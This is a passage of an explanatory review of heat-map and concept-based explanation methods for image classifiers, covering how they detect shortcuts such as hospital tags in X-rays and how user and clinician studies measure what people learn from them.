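None of these maps came from a network that diagnosed pneumonia. The evidence that such networks used the hospital an X-ray came from is a separate experiment. Zech and colleagues varied the pneumonia rates in training sets of 20,000 patients from Mount Sinai and NIH. When the rate was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the hospitals' own X-rays but fell to 0.641 on Indiana's.

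### Generated images in the COVID-19 case

Early in the pandemic, many research groups trained COVID-19 classifiers on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. Any difference between the sources then predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this set-up with 408 positive X-rays, gathered from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. They reported that the network lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

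They made heat maps with Expected Gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baseline images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted the left and right markers, arrows drawn on the X-ray, the image edges or the diaphragm.

DeGrave and colleagues trained a CycleGAN to find out how the two collections differed. This system of networks learns to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative, so a person can compare an X-ray with its altered version. The system changed the opacity of the lungs, which is a genuine sign of disease, but it also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The researchers attribute the border differences to how patients were positioned and X-rayed.

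The generated images show differences between the collections, some of which the classifier may have ignored. The classifier reliably assigned the altered X-rays to their new class, so the changes included enough of what it relied on to change its classification, but this doesn't show how much each change mattered. To test one change at a time, the researchers edited X-rays by hand.

Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray lowered the network's log odds of COVID-19 by 5.63 for the positive X-ray and raised them by 13.85 for the negative one. These shifts were significantly larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. In another negative X-ray, moving the shoulders to the top of the picture raised the log odds by 6.57, which multiplies the odds by about 700. The heat map highlighted the shoulders only after the move, so the map of the original X-ray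 did not show that their position mattered.

DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing at a new hospital can miss some shortcuts. For example, networks could recognise a patient's sex at hospitals they had not trained on, so a classifier that used sex to predict disease might still do well there if disease rates differed between the sexes in the same way as in the training data.

### Planting a shortcut on purpose

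These cases can't show how often heat maps miss a shortcut, because there may be other shortcuts that nobody found. Researchers can get a better estimate by planting a shortcut in the training images, checking that the network relies on it, and seeing whether the maps reveal it.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. The trained network could tell sky from bamboo 97% of the time with no animal in the picture, so it had learned the backgrounds. The researchers tested 15 heat-map methods, including plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation but not Grad-CAM.

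They used SSIM to compare each map with an ideal map that gave all the importance to the background. Thirteen of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two, which square the gradients or take their variance, scored below 0.08, and random maps scored almost zero. All 15 methods scored at least 0.78 against a second ideal map, but this test was easier because it used each method's own map of the background without an animal. Most of the methods therefore revealed the shortcut to someone who already knew what it was.

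Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether such methods also help when the developer doesn't know the shortcut. They used hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each collection, they planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the images of one class, $j$. They measured a network's reliance on the shortcut by

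$$P\big(\hat{y}(x_s) = j \;\big|\; \hat{y}(x) \neq j\big)$$

where $x$ is an image without the shortcut, $x_s$ is the same image with it, and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class. A network relied on the shortcut if this probability was above 0.85. A normal network had to score below 0.1 for every class and all three shortcuts.

This study tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image), integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation. It didn't include Grad-CAM either. For images that contained the shortcut, the table shows how closely the heat maps matched an ideal map that highlighted only the shortcut, as measured by SSIM.

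| Images and shortcut | Network | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, tag | Relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Bone age, tag | Normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dog breeds, tag | Relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog breeds, tag | Normal | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Bone age, blur | Relies on the blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

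The maps matched the tag much better than the blur. But another table in the paper's appendix gives different scores (0.70, 0.84, 0.49 and 0.92) for what seems to be the same comparison on the bone-age blur. Unless the two tables measure different things, one must be wrong, so the result for blur is much less certain than for the tag.

The rows for normal networks show a high risk of false alarms. With dog breeds, plain gradients matched the tag slightly better for the network that ignored the tag than for the one that relied on it. SSIM may exaggerate the similarity, because two mostly dark maps agree over most of the image. Even so, a developer who saw one of these maps highlight a tag would have little reason to conclude that the network used it.

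To simulate an unknown shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' maps on images without the shortcut. They reasoned that if the maps were alike, a developer would see no sign of it. For the bone-age tag, the similarity was 0.75 with Guided Backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 with the other methods, which they count as weak by their own rule of thumb. They still conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown tag. The low scores don't establish this, but it is probably right, since a developer usually has only one network, and separately trained networks can produce different maps anyway.

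### Concepts and training images

The 2022 study also tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example images. When the researchers supplied examples of the shortcuts, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the bones of the wrist, the results for the two networks were too similar to reveal the shortcut. TCAV produced fewer false alarms than the heat maps, but the user has to think of the right concept first.

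A related method called ACE searches for concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, so it should need less guesswork. But when Adebayo and colleagues tried it, the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

The third approach ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. When the test image contained the shortcut, more of the top-ranked training images did too. The developer again has to choose a test image with the shortcut and notice what it shares with the top-ranked images.

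Some papers are more optimistic. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare different kinds of explanations when the shortcut is unknown, and suggests in its subtitle that some "may be effective". *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) planted a known shortcut and found that SG-IG-SQ, a variant of integrated gradients, was the most promising of the methods it tested. That result may help a developer choose a method, but it doesn't show that the method would reveal a shortcut nobody suspected.

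### Tests with Grad-CAM

Two more recent experiments did include Grad-CAM. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) trained a network with a red patch as a shortcut. The network then mistook a sheep for a cow in a picture without the patch. The Grad-CAM map mainly highlighted the sheep, and it couldn't highlight the patch because the patch wasn't in the picture. The training image that most influenced the decision showed another sheep, and a map of the influential pixels in that image highlighted the red patch.

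*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a network that had learned to rely on a small marker. On images with the marker, the brightest point of the heat map fell on it 100% of the time with Grad-CAM and 96% with a map of pixel gradients. On images without the marker, the brightest point still fell on the marker's usual place 92% of the time with Grad-CAM and 56% with pixel gradients. According to the textbook, this suggests that Grad-CAM is the more trustworthy detector, because the network still depended on that place.

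This is possible, since the absence of a marker can also be evidence. But a bright spot over an empty part of the picture could be an error, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed with regions that a network could not use. The 92% figure is good evidence only if the heat maps of a network trained without the marker rarely peak in the same place. The result also can't be a general rule, because Grad-CAM highlighted the animal in the red-patch experiment.

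### Does the position of the shortcut matter?

*Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023) repeats a common view that heat maps can explain only spatial shortcuts. On this view, a heat map should make it easy to spot a shortcut based on a tag in the corner, but hard to spot one based on a blur or tint across the whole image. A shortcut based on the object's texture should also be hard to spot, because the highlight falls on the object, where the reader expects it.

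The source tags and metal tokens fit this pattern, as do Zech and colleagues' inverted colours, which people noticed only when they looked at the X-rays themselves. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a 2021 study, *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, which found heat maps ineffective for artefacts that people can't easily see.

Other cases don't fit. The sky and bamboo backgrounds covered most of the picture, but most of the methods highlighted them. Gender was a property of the person, and any sensible map of a doctor would highlight the person anyway, but the maps still helped. The aeroplane padding had its own place at the border, but people who looked at the maps missed it.

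These exceptions suggest that it matters more whether the highlight falls somewhere the reader considers irrelevant. A background can qualify even if it fills most of the image, as long as it is separate from the object. Comparing the tag with the blur can't test this, because they differ in visibility as well as position. A better experiment would put the same tag in the corner, on the object and at random positions, and compare how often people find it.

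A heat map is more informative to a developer when it highlights a suspicious region than when it highlights the expected one. In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019), some heat maps for a skin-lesion classifier highlighted the dark corners of the photograph. The paper suggests that doctors could ignore a prediction when its map clearly highlights an irrelevant region like this, but warns that a map highlighting the lesion doesn't show that the network has learned anything medically meaningful.

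## What do people learn about a network from its heat maps?

User studies of heat maps usually measure how much people trust a network, how accurately they do a task with its help, or how well they can predict its output. A map can improve one of these and leave the others unchanged. Predicting the output is the most direct test of what people have learned about the network, but someone can predict the output correctly without knowing which feature the network uses.

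### Judging the picture

Selvaraju and colleagues tested their method on crowd workers in two studies. For the first, they took photographs that contained two kinds of object and made pictures explaining a network's score for one of them. Forty-three workers said which object each picture showed. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation. The wording of the question suggests that workers had only the two objects to choose from. If so, guessing would be right 50% of the time, which means Guided Backpropagation was no better than guessing and Guided Grad-CAM was better but still unreliable.

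In the second study, 54 workers compared pictures from VGG-16 and AlexNet and rated which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to +2. VGG-16 was more accurate, with a mean average precision of 79.09 on PASCAL photographs against AlexNet's 69.20. The researchers used only photographs that both networks classified correctly, so the workers had to judge from the pictures. VGG-16's average rating was +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and +1.00 with Guided Backpropagation alone, so most of the preference for VGG-16 appeared without Grad-CAM.

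Neither study tests whether people know which feature the network used. Workers in the first could name the object by recognising its outline, and workers in the second could choose the clearer picture. The second study compared only one pair of networks, so it can't show whether workers would still pick the better network if the worse one produced clearer pictures. Both studies used Guided Grad-CAM, whose outlines and textures come from Guided Backpropagation, so they provide little evidence about what people learn from a plain Grad-CAM map.

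Several later papers measured "trust" by a vote. Chattopadhay and colleagues showed 13 people Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps for 250 images and asked which best described the object. Grad-CAM++ scored 109.69 and Grad-CAM 56.08, and the two did about equally well on the rest. For *SS-CAM* (2020), a smoothed version of Score-CAM, ten people chose among six maps. One version of SS-CAM got 20.60% of the votes and Grad-CAM got 9.76%. In these studies, people voted on how the maps looked. Crowd workers also thought Grad-CAM's maps were more focused on the object than HiResCAM's, even though HiResCAM's maps are more faithful.

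Researchers can also ask people whether they understand the network, but people may overestimate their understanding. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the network's decision. Ratings like these can be too generous. In a study described by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 27 ophthalmologists tested on six kinds of AI output often thought they understood the output better than they did.

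### Predicting the network's output

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured people's understanding of a network by how well they predicted its choices. Participants saw five photographs, each with the network's choice between two classes. Most also saw a heat map for each photograph, but one group trained without maps. Participants then predicted the network's choice for seven new photographs without maps, and repeated the cycle twice. Another group trained with maps of generally eye-catching regions, made without using the network, in case any map at all made people pay more attention.

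The researchers recruited 1,150 people online and analysed 723 after removing uncooperative ones, with about 30 in each group. Their score, called utility, is

$$\text{Utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training with maps}}{\text{accuracy after training without maps}}$$

combined over the three cycles. A value above 1 means that the maps helped. The experiment had three tasks:

- **Husky or wolf.** The network had learned to use the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. Half of the examples were mistakes, so participants who relied on their own knowledge of dogs and wolves would do no better than guessing.
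- **Leaf family.** Participants had to work out how a network distinguished two plant families whose leaves can't be told apart by shape. The useful clues were details such as the veins and the leaf's edge.
- **Kit fox or red fox.** A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet often confused these two species, and again half of the examples were mistakes.

| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaf family | Kit fox or red fox |
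|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map made without the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement over training without maps. Grad-CAM was the best method for huskies and wolves, where it raised average accuracy from about 62% to 82%. For the leaves, its improvement wasn't significant. Its coarse grid may have been a disadvantage there, since the much finer plain gradients went from joint worst of the six methods to joint best. No method helped with the foxes.

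Colin and colleagues attribute the failure to heat maps showing where to look but not what to look for. If a map highlights a fox's ears, the participant still doesn't know whether the network responds to pointed or rounded ears, or to ears with a narrow or broad base. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, using a score that approximates human judgements of similarity, and found that the maps were less useful when the regions were more alike. Neither the maps' deletion scores nor their visual complexity, estimated from how well they compressed as JPEGs, explained the failure.

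This account fits the argument about stripes and ears, but three tasks are not enough to establish it. In the fox task, unlike the others, the researchers chose two classes that the network often confused, so there may have been no simple rule for participants to learn, whatever the explanation showed. A better test would be to give some participants the same foxes with an explanation that named the feature, and see whether their predictions improved.

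Even the success with huskies and wolves doesn't show that people learned which feature the network uses. Someone who notices that the map highlights snow can predict "wolf" for the next snowy photograph without knowing whether the network responds to the snow's colour, texture or brightness. To test whether participants knew, the researchers would have needed pictures of things like grey snow or a white floor.

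### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

People often want to know whether to believe a prediction. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies, each with 50 online participants, covering Grad-CAM and three other methods. In one task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw four explanations of the same image, each for a different class, and picked the class they thought was correct and the class they thought the network had chosen. The researchers hid the class names so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew.

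| Grad-CAM task | Birds, network right | Birds, network wrong | ImageNet, network right | ImageNet, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed a single prediction | 72.4% | 67.2% | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| Picked the correct class from four | 71.2% | 26.4% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| Picked the network's choice from four | 69.2% | 53.6% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

On bird images, participants believed wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes. But no group did the task without maps, so the results don't show how much of the belief came from the maps. People may simply assume that a computer is usually right.

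The four-way choice is more informative because guessing is right only 25% of the time. When the network was wrong about a bird, participants identified its choice more than half the time but found the correct class no more often than by guessing. The maps therefore helped them predict the network's choice, with almost no indication of whether it was justified. When the network was right, participants found the correct class 71.2% of the time, probably because it was also the network's choice.

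*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales. That objection mainly concerns methods that compare an image with stored examples, and is weaker when people choose among four maps.

Participants still valued explanations. Across all four methods, they would choose a network without explanations over one with them only if it was more accurate, by at least 6.2 percentage points for a low-risk use and 10.9 points for a high-risk one. They rated their own understanding at 3.8 out of 5 before learning how well they had done, and 3.5 afterward.

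### Classifying images together

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested whether heat maps make people and a network more accurate together. They gave 320 online participants a photograph, ResNet-34's predicted label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a heat map from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the class. Others saw a map of the most noticeable object, made by a separate program that did not use the classifier. The last group saw the three most similar training images with the predicted label.

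The table gives average accuracy over a deliberately difficult set of images. The network was wrong about two thirds of them, half of those because the researchers had altered the image to fool it.

| What participants saw besides the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
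| Confidence and noticeable-object map | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Confidence and similar training images | 76.08% | 57.20% |

Grad-CAM made almost no difference on either collection. On dog breeds, Extremal Perturbation and the similar images made people significantly less accurate. Rejecting every label would have given about 67% accuracy on dogs, and all five groups did worse than that.

The researchers then estimated the results for unaltered photographs in their usual proportions, and the maps looked more useful. On ImageNet, the network alone reached 80.79% accuracy when it accepted labels above a fixed confidence. People who saw only the confidence reached 84.79%, and those who saw heat maps reached up to 88.77%. But the noticeable-object map gave a similar improvement, so the benefit probably didn't come from learning about the classifier. A highlight on the main object may just help people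 check what is in a cluttered picture.

On ordinary dog photographs, the network alone scored 81.14%, and people with heat maps did worse. The paper's abstract says the maps hurt the team, but people who saw only the network's confidence also did worse than the network. The more likely problem is that most people can't tell 120 breeds apart, and a highlight on a dog's body doesn't teach them how. Showing people similar training images raised accuracy to 82.88%, perhaps because they could compare the dogs directly.

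In a small follow-up on ImageNet, even machine learning researchers did worse with Grad-CAM (five people, averaging 68.00% accuracy) than with similar images (six people, averaging 76.67%). Nguyen and colleagues also found that a map's overlap with the object hardly predicted whether people answered correctly, with correlations of 0.22 at most.

### Doctors' trust and accuracy

Researchers seldom test heat maps with the doctors who would use them. A review, *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), found that 48 of 78 studies used class activation maps. Of the 22 studies that measured how faithful their explanations were, only four reported evidence from users that the explanations improved users' decisions or helped them trust the system to the right degree.

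Ud Din and colleagues found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Most used some kind of heat map, and 20 used Grad-CAM. Explanations increased trust or confidence in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and improved diagnosis in 23 of 34. About two thirds of the 51 studies included ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers judged only eight to have a low risk of bias.

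The count for diagnosis also mixes the effect of the explanation with that of the prediction. In one study the review lists, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the network's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and SmoothGrad maps. The gain from adding the maps wasn't statistically significant, and 31% of the decisions that the neurosurgeons changed because of the maps were changes for the worse.

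Results from hospitals conflict. In one emergency department, 45 physicians received predictions and Grad-CAM maps for chest X-rays of possible COVID-19 cases during their normal work, but didn't change their diagnoses. Another study with Grad-CAM reported a significant improvement at three centres. As the review reports them, neither result separates the effect of the map from the effect of the prediction.

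Clinicians' opinions of the maps vary just as much. In a survey of 97 clinicians, Grad-CAM got high ratings for trust and clarity. But in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a study of a muscle disease, seven radiologists found the highlights too broad. Five fully distrusted the system and the other two leaned toward distrust. Surgeons in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* gave heat maps the lowest average satisfaction score of the techniques they compared. One surgeon complained that "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident about its predictions".

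Trusting a network more is useful only when its predictions are correct. The largest experiment that Ud Din and colleagues describe covered 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, and heat maps didn't reduce the radiologists' reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed those maps by hand, so a faulty mapping method can't explain the result. In an eye-tracking study, physicians looked at the highlights no more closely when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe. A heat map therefore does little to protect against a wrong prediction if the doctor doesn't examine the map critically.

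### When the place is the answer

Differences in what participants had to work out partly explain the conflict between the positive and negative results. Heat maps helped most with the husky and wolf photographs, where people could predict the network's output from the location of the highlight alone. They helped least with foxes and dog breeds, where the highlighted parts look alike and people needed to know which details mattered.

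Some medical tasks also depend mainly on finding the right place. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read lung images first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. A highlight can plausibly help someone find a small tumour they would otherwise miss, but some of the improvement may come from seeing the same images a second time. Even if the maps did help, that wouldn't mean the radiologists understood the network any better.

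Diagnosing genetic conditions from photographs of faces is closer to the fox task, because every patient has eyes, a nose and a mouth in roughly the same places. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians chose among five genetic conditions or "unaffected", first on their own and then with a network's help. One group saw only the network's predictions and probabilities, while the other also saw heat maps and scores for regions of the face. Participants found the support useful, particularly when it agreed with their own reasoning, but it had little effect on their diagnoses.

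None of these experiments asked participants to name the feature the network used and then checked their answer by changing that feature in the image. With the tiger cat, for instance, researchers could show people the heat map, ask them to predict the network's output after the stripes are painted out, and compare their predictions with the actual output.

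## Which methods identify the feature as well as the place?

Networks P and Q had identical heat maps, but a list of their channel weights would distinguish them. In a real network the channels are labelled only by number, so someone also has to find out what each one responds to.

### Naming the channels

Selvaraju and colleagues tried this with a VGG-16 that recognises scenes. They sorted the channels of the last convolutional layer by their Grad-CAM weight for the predicted class, then looked up names for the top five and bottom five. For a picture of a bookstore, the top names included "book" and "shelf", and the bottom names included "sky", "road", "water" and "car". The network mislabelled another picture, which contained no rope, as "rope bridge". The top names for that prediction included "water" and "bridge", which makes the mistake easier to understand.

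The names came from Network Dissection, a method that Bau and colleagues published in 2017. It needs images in which people have outlined and labelled things. Its image collection, Broden, has 63,305 images and 1,197 labels for objects, parts, materials, colours, textures and scenes, according to *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025). For each channel, the method marks the areas where the channel is most active and measures their overlap with each label's outlines as intersection over union (IoU). It names the channel after the label with the highest IoU, if that IoU is above a threshold.

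Selvaraju and colleagues set the threshold at 0.05 to suppress noisy names. This is lenient, since an active area and an outlined area of the same size need to share only about a tenth of their area to pass. But the threshold can still reject a good detector. If a channel responds only to door handles, and a handle covers 3% of a door, its IoU with "door" is 0.03, even though every highlighted pixel lies on a door. Something similar may have happened with a picture that the network labelled "elevator door". Grad-CAM highlighted the door, but the list of names didn't mention doors because the channels that detect them had failed the threshold.

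Sorting by weight can also mislead, because a weight shows how the score would respond if the channel became more active, not how much the channel contributed to the score for this picture. Suppose two channels have weights of 4 and 2, and their feature maps add up to 0 and 3. Their contributions are 0 and 6, so only the channel with the smaller weight affected the score. A "sky" channel with a large negative weight also adds nothing to the score for a picture of a bookstore if the channel is inactive there. Sorting by weight times activity is better for explaining one picture.

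### Why a channel may not have one meaning

Achtibat and colleagues examined channel 361 in a late layer of VGG-16, which responded to the white lettering of watermarks. The same channel also helped the network recognise pumas by their whiskers and spiders' webs by their threads. "Thin pale lines" might describe all three, but someone who had seen only the watermarks would have chosen too narrow a name.

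Several channels can also match one concept. Kuroki and Yamasaki compared the two channels that existing naming methods found to be the best matches for each concept, and the more suitable channel varied from picture to picture.

Ordinary training doesn't require a network to keep each feature in its own channel. The next layer works with weighted sums of channels, so it can recover a feature that is spread over several of them. Suppose stripes give two channels the values (2, 1), and the colour orange gives them (1, 2). Both channels respond to both features, so neither can be labelled with just one. But if we double the first value, subtract the second and divide by 3, we get 1 for stripes alone and 0 for orange alone. In this network, "stripes" is a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed proportion between the channels' values.

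### TCAV: testing a direction

In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues published testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method for finding such directions. The user collects pictures of a concept, such as striped surfaces, and a set of random pictures. A program runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer and fits a linear classifier to separate their activations. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points toward the concept's side.

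For each image $x$ of a class, the program then calculates how fast the class score changes as the activations $A$ move in that direction:

$$D(x) = \nabla_{\!A} S_c(x)\cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which $D(x)$ is positive. If moving toward "stripes" raises the score for "tiger cat" in 80 of 100 photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. The program repeats the process with other random pictures to check that a meaningless direction wouldn't score as high. The TCAV score uses only the sign of $D(x)$, so a class that depends slightly on stripes in every image gets the same score as one that depends on them heavily.

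The choice of direction can also change the sign of TCAV's result. In the two-channel example, suppose that the amount of orange varies widely in both sets of pictures, and that the class score is the first channel plus three times the second. The boundary that best separates striped pictures from the others does not depend on orange, so $v$ points along (2, −1). A step in that direction changes the score by 2 − 3 = −1, so TCAV would show stripes lowering the score. But adding stripes to a picture raises the channels by 2 and 1, which raises the score by 5. The difference between the two groups' average activations is (2, 1), which gives the right sign. Some newer methods use this difference instead of a classifier.

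TCAV describes a class in general and shows no location. A later variant, Visual-TCAV, averages the concept vector over positions and uses the result as channel weights, which in effect produces a class activation map for a concept instead of a class. In both versions the user has to think of the concept first, as in the tests with planted hospital tags.

### Concept Relevance Propagation

Achtibat and colleagues start from the network's channels instead. Their method, Concept Relevance Propagation or CRP, extends layer-wise relevance propagation. At each unit, the older method divides the unit's share of the class score, its relevance $R_j$, among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

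$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_m a_m w_{mj}}\,R_j$$

where $a_i$ is the activity of input $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is its weight. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2.

CRP pauses this process at a chosen layer, keeps the relevance of one channel, sets the relevance of the others to zero, and then continues back to the pixels. This produces a heat map of that channel's part in the decision. The sum of the map's values shows how much the channel contributed, so a researcher can rank the channels for a single image.

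To show what a channel responds to, the researchers collect pieces of other images. The usual choice is the images that activate the channel most, but the researchers prefer those in which the channel was most relevant to the prediction. For the watermark channels, the images with the highest activation suggested a response to white strokes in general, while those with the highest relevance showed strokes in written characters.

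The ordinary map of the Northern Flicker did not show whether the colour or the shape of its black eye and red stripe mattered. CRP partly answers this question. The channel that contributed most had examples with dotted textures, and its map covered the bird's body. Another channel's examples were all red, and it also responded to a streak of red in the tail, which suggests that colour mattered. The names "dots" and "red spot" are the researchers' interpretations of the examples. The red patches might have something else in common, and recolouring the stripe would help to test this.

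Example images alone can mislead us about a channel's role. Achtibat and colleagues found four channels that all responded to buttons. For a remote control, the two that preferred round buttons raised the score, one that preferred keyboard keys lowered it, and the fourth had no relevance. For a laptop, the roles of the round-button and keyboard channels were almost reversed. Maps of where the four channels were active would have looked much the same.

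In a photograph of a safe, the ordinary map highlighted a band with a watermark. To test the watermark's importance, the researchers set the 20 channels most relevant to it to zero, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence. The channels helped the prediction but weren't decisive, so the network must have recognised the safe by other features as well. Images in several other classes, including "mop", "screw" and "can opener", had similar watermarks. Removing channel 361 from the network would be a poor remedy, because it would also affect predictions for the pumas and the spiders' webs.

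### Can people use these explanations?

Achtibat and colleagues trained two classifiers, one of which learned to use a thick black border around the image. Participants saw explanations for images with the border and said whether the border had affected the prediction. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Explanation | Right when the border mattered | Right when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
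| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

CRP's advantage was large and statistically significant. When the network had ignored the border, participants using Grad-CAM still blamed it almost half of the time. Participants felt most confident with integrated gradients, which hardly helped them, and found CRP the least clear.

The participants knew which artefact to look for, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have affected the results. A border also occupies its own part of the image, so participants didn't have to distinguish two features in the same region. The study is good evidence that CRP helps people check for a feature they already suspect, but weaker evidence that it would help them discover which property of a fox's ears a network uses.

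### CRAFT: discovering concepts by factorisation

CRAFT, which Fel and colleagues published in 2023, looks for directions without being given any examples of concepts. It cuts images of a class into pieces, runs them through part of the network, and writes the results in a table $A$ with one row per piece and one column per channel. It then approximates the table by a product of two smaller ones:

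$$A \approx U W^{\top}, \qquad U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, a direction in activation space, and each row of $U$ gives the strengths of the concepts in one piece. In the two-channel example, the activations (4, 5) are one part stripes and two parts orange: (4, 5) = 1×(2, 1) + 2×(1, 2). Because the numbers can't be negative, concepts can't cancel each other out. This tends to produce concepts that correspond to parts or textures.

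When a concept seems to mix several things, CRAFT can split it by repeating the factorisation in an earlier layer. CRAFT also makes a heat map for each concept and ranks the concepts by Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in the class score comes from varying each concept's strength. A person then names each concept by looking at the pieces in which it is strongest.

The main theoretical problem is that several factorisations can fit the same table. The activations (4, 5) also equal 4×(1, 0) + 5×(0, 1), which treats each channel as a separate concept. This factorisation reproduces the activations equally well, so the network's prediction stays the same, but the concepts differ.

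Hossain, Amirli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heatmaps*, compared non-negative factorisation with principal component analysis and clustering on ResNet-50. Principal component analysis had a reconstruction error of 0.38 and an instability score of 0.28. Clustering was far more stable, at 0.01, but its error was 0.50. Non-negative factorisation had an error of 0.40 and an instability of 0.09, and they chose it as a compromise. That choice is reasonable, but a stable set of concepts can still differ from the features the network uses.

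### Fixing the names before the factorisation

CRAFT names the concepts last, whereas *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with the names. The method, language-anchored decomposition, prompts a language model for 25 short phrases that describe a class. For a cat, these might include "pointy ears" and "whiskers". It then uses CLIP to estimate where in an image each phrase applies. It draws a small red circle at one position, measures how well CLIP matches the marked image to the phrase, and repeats this over a grid of positions.

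These maps replace $U$. The program leaves the classifier unchanged and only has to find the directions $W$ that best reproduce its activations. For a new image, it keeps $W$ fixed and computes how strong each concept is in each cell, which gives a heat map for each named concept.

Akash and colleagues tested several methods on 500 ImageNet classes with ResNet-34. Insertion adds the most important concepts and measures how well the prediction recovers, while deletion removes them and measures how much it worsens. A higher score is better on both. ICE is an older factorisation method, and FACE adjusts its concepts so that the reconstruction gives the same predictions as the original.

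| Method | Predictions preserved | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.997 | 0.907 | 0.545 |
| CRAFT | 0.976 | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| FACE | 0.998 | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| Language-anchored decomposition | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| The same, without the language maps | 1.000 | 0.942 | 0.507 |

The last two rows show why uniqueness matters. Both factorisations preserved every prediction to three decimal places, but removing the top concepts did much more damage in one than in the other. Preserving the predictions is therefore too weak a test of whether the concepts are right.

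On retinal photographs, language-anchored decomposition had the best deletion score, 0.954 against 0.863 for FACE. In one image, the map for "drusen-like structures" covered the yellow deposits typical of age-related macular degeneration.

The names are less reliable than these scores suggest. CLIP's maps contain only locations, so $W$ reflects whatever the classifier's channels were doing at those locations. If "stripes" and "pointy ears" have the same map in every image, the factorisation can't determine which phrase belongs to which channel, just as a heat map can't show which of two features in the same place the network used.

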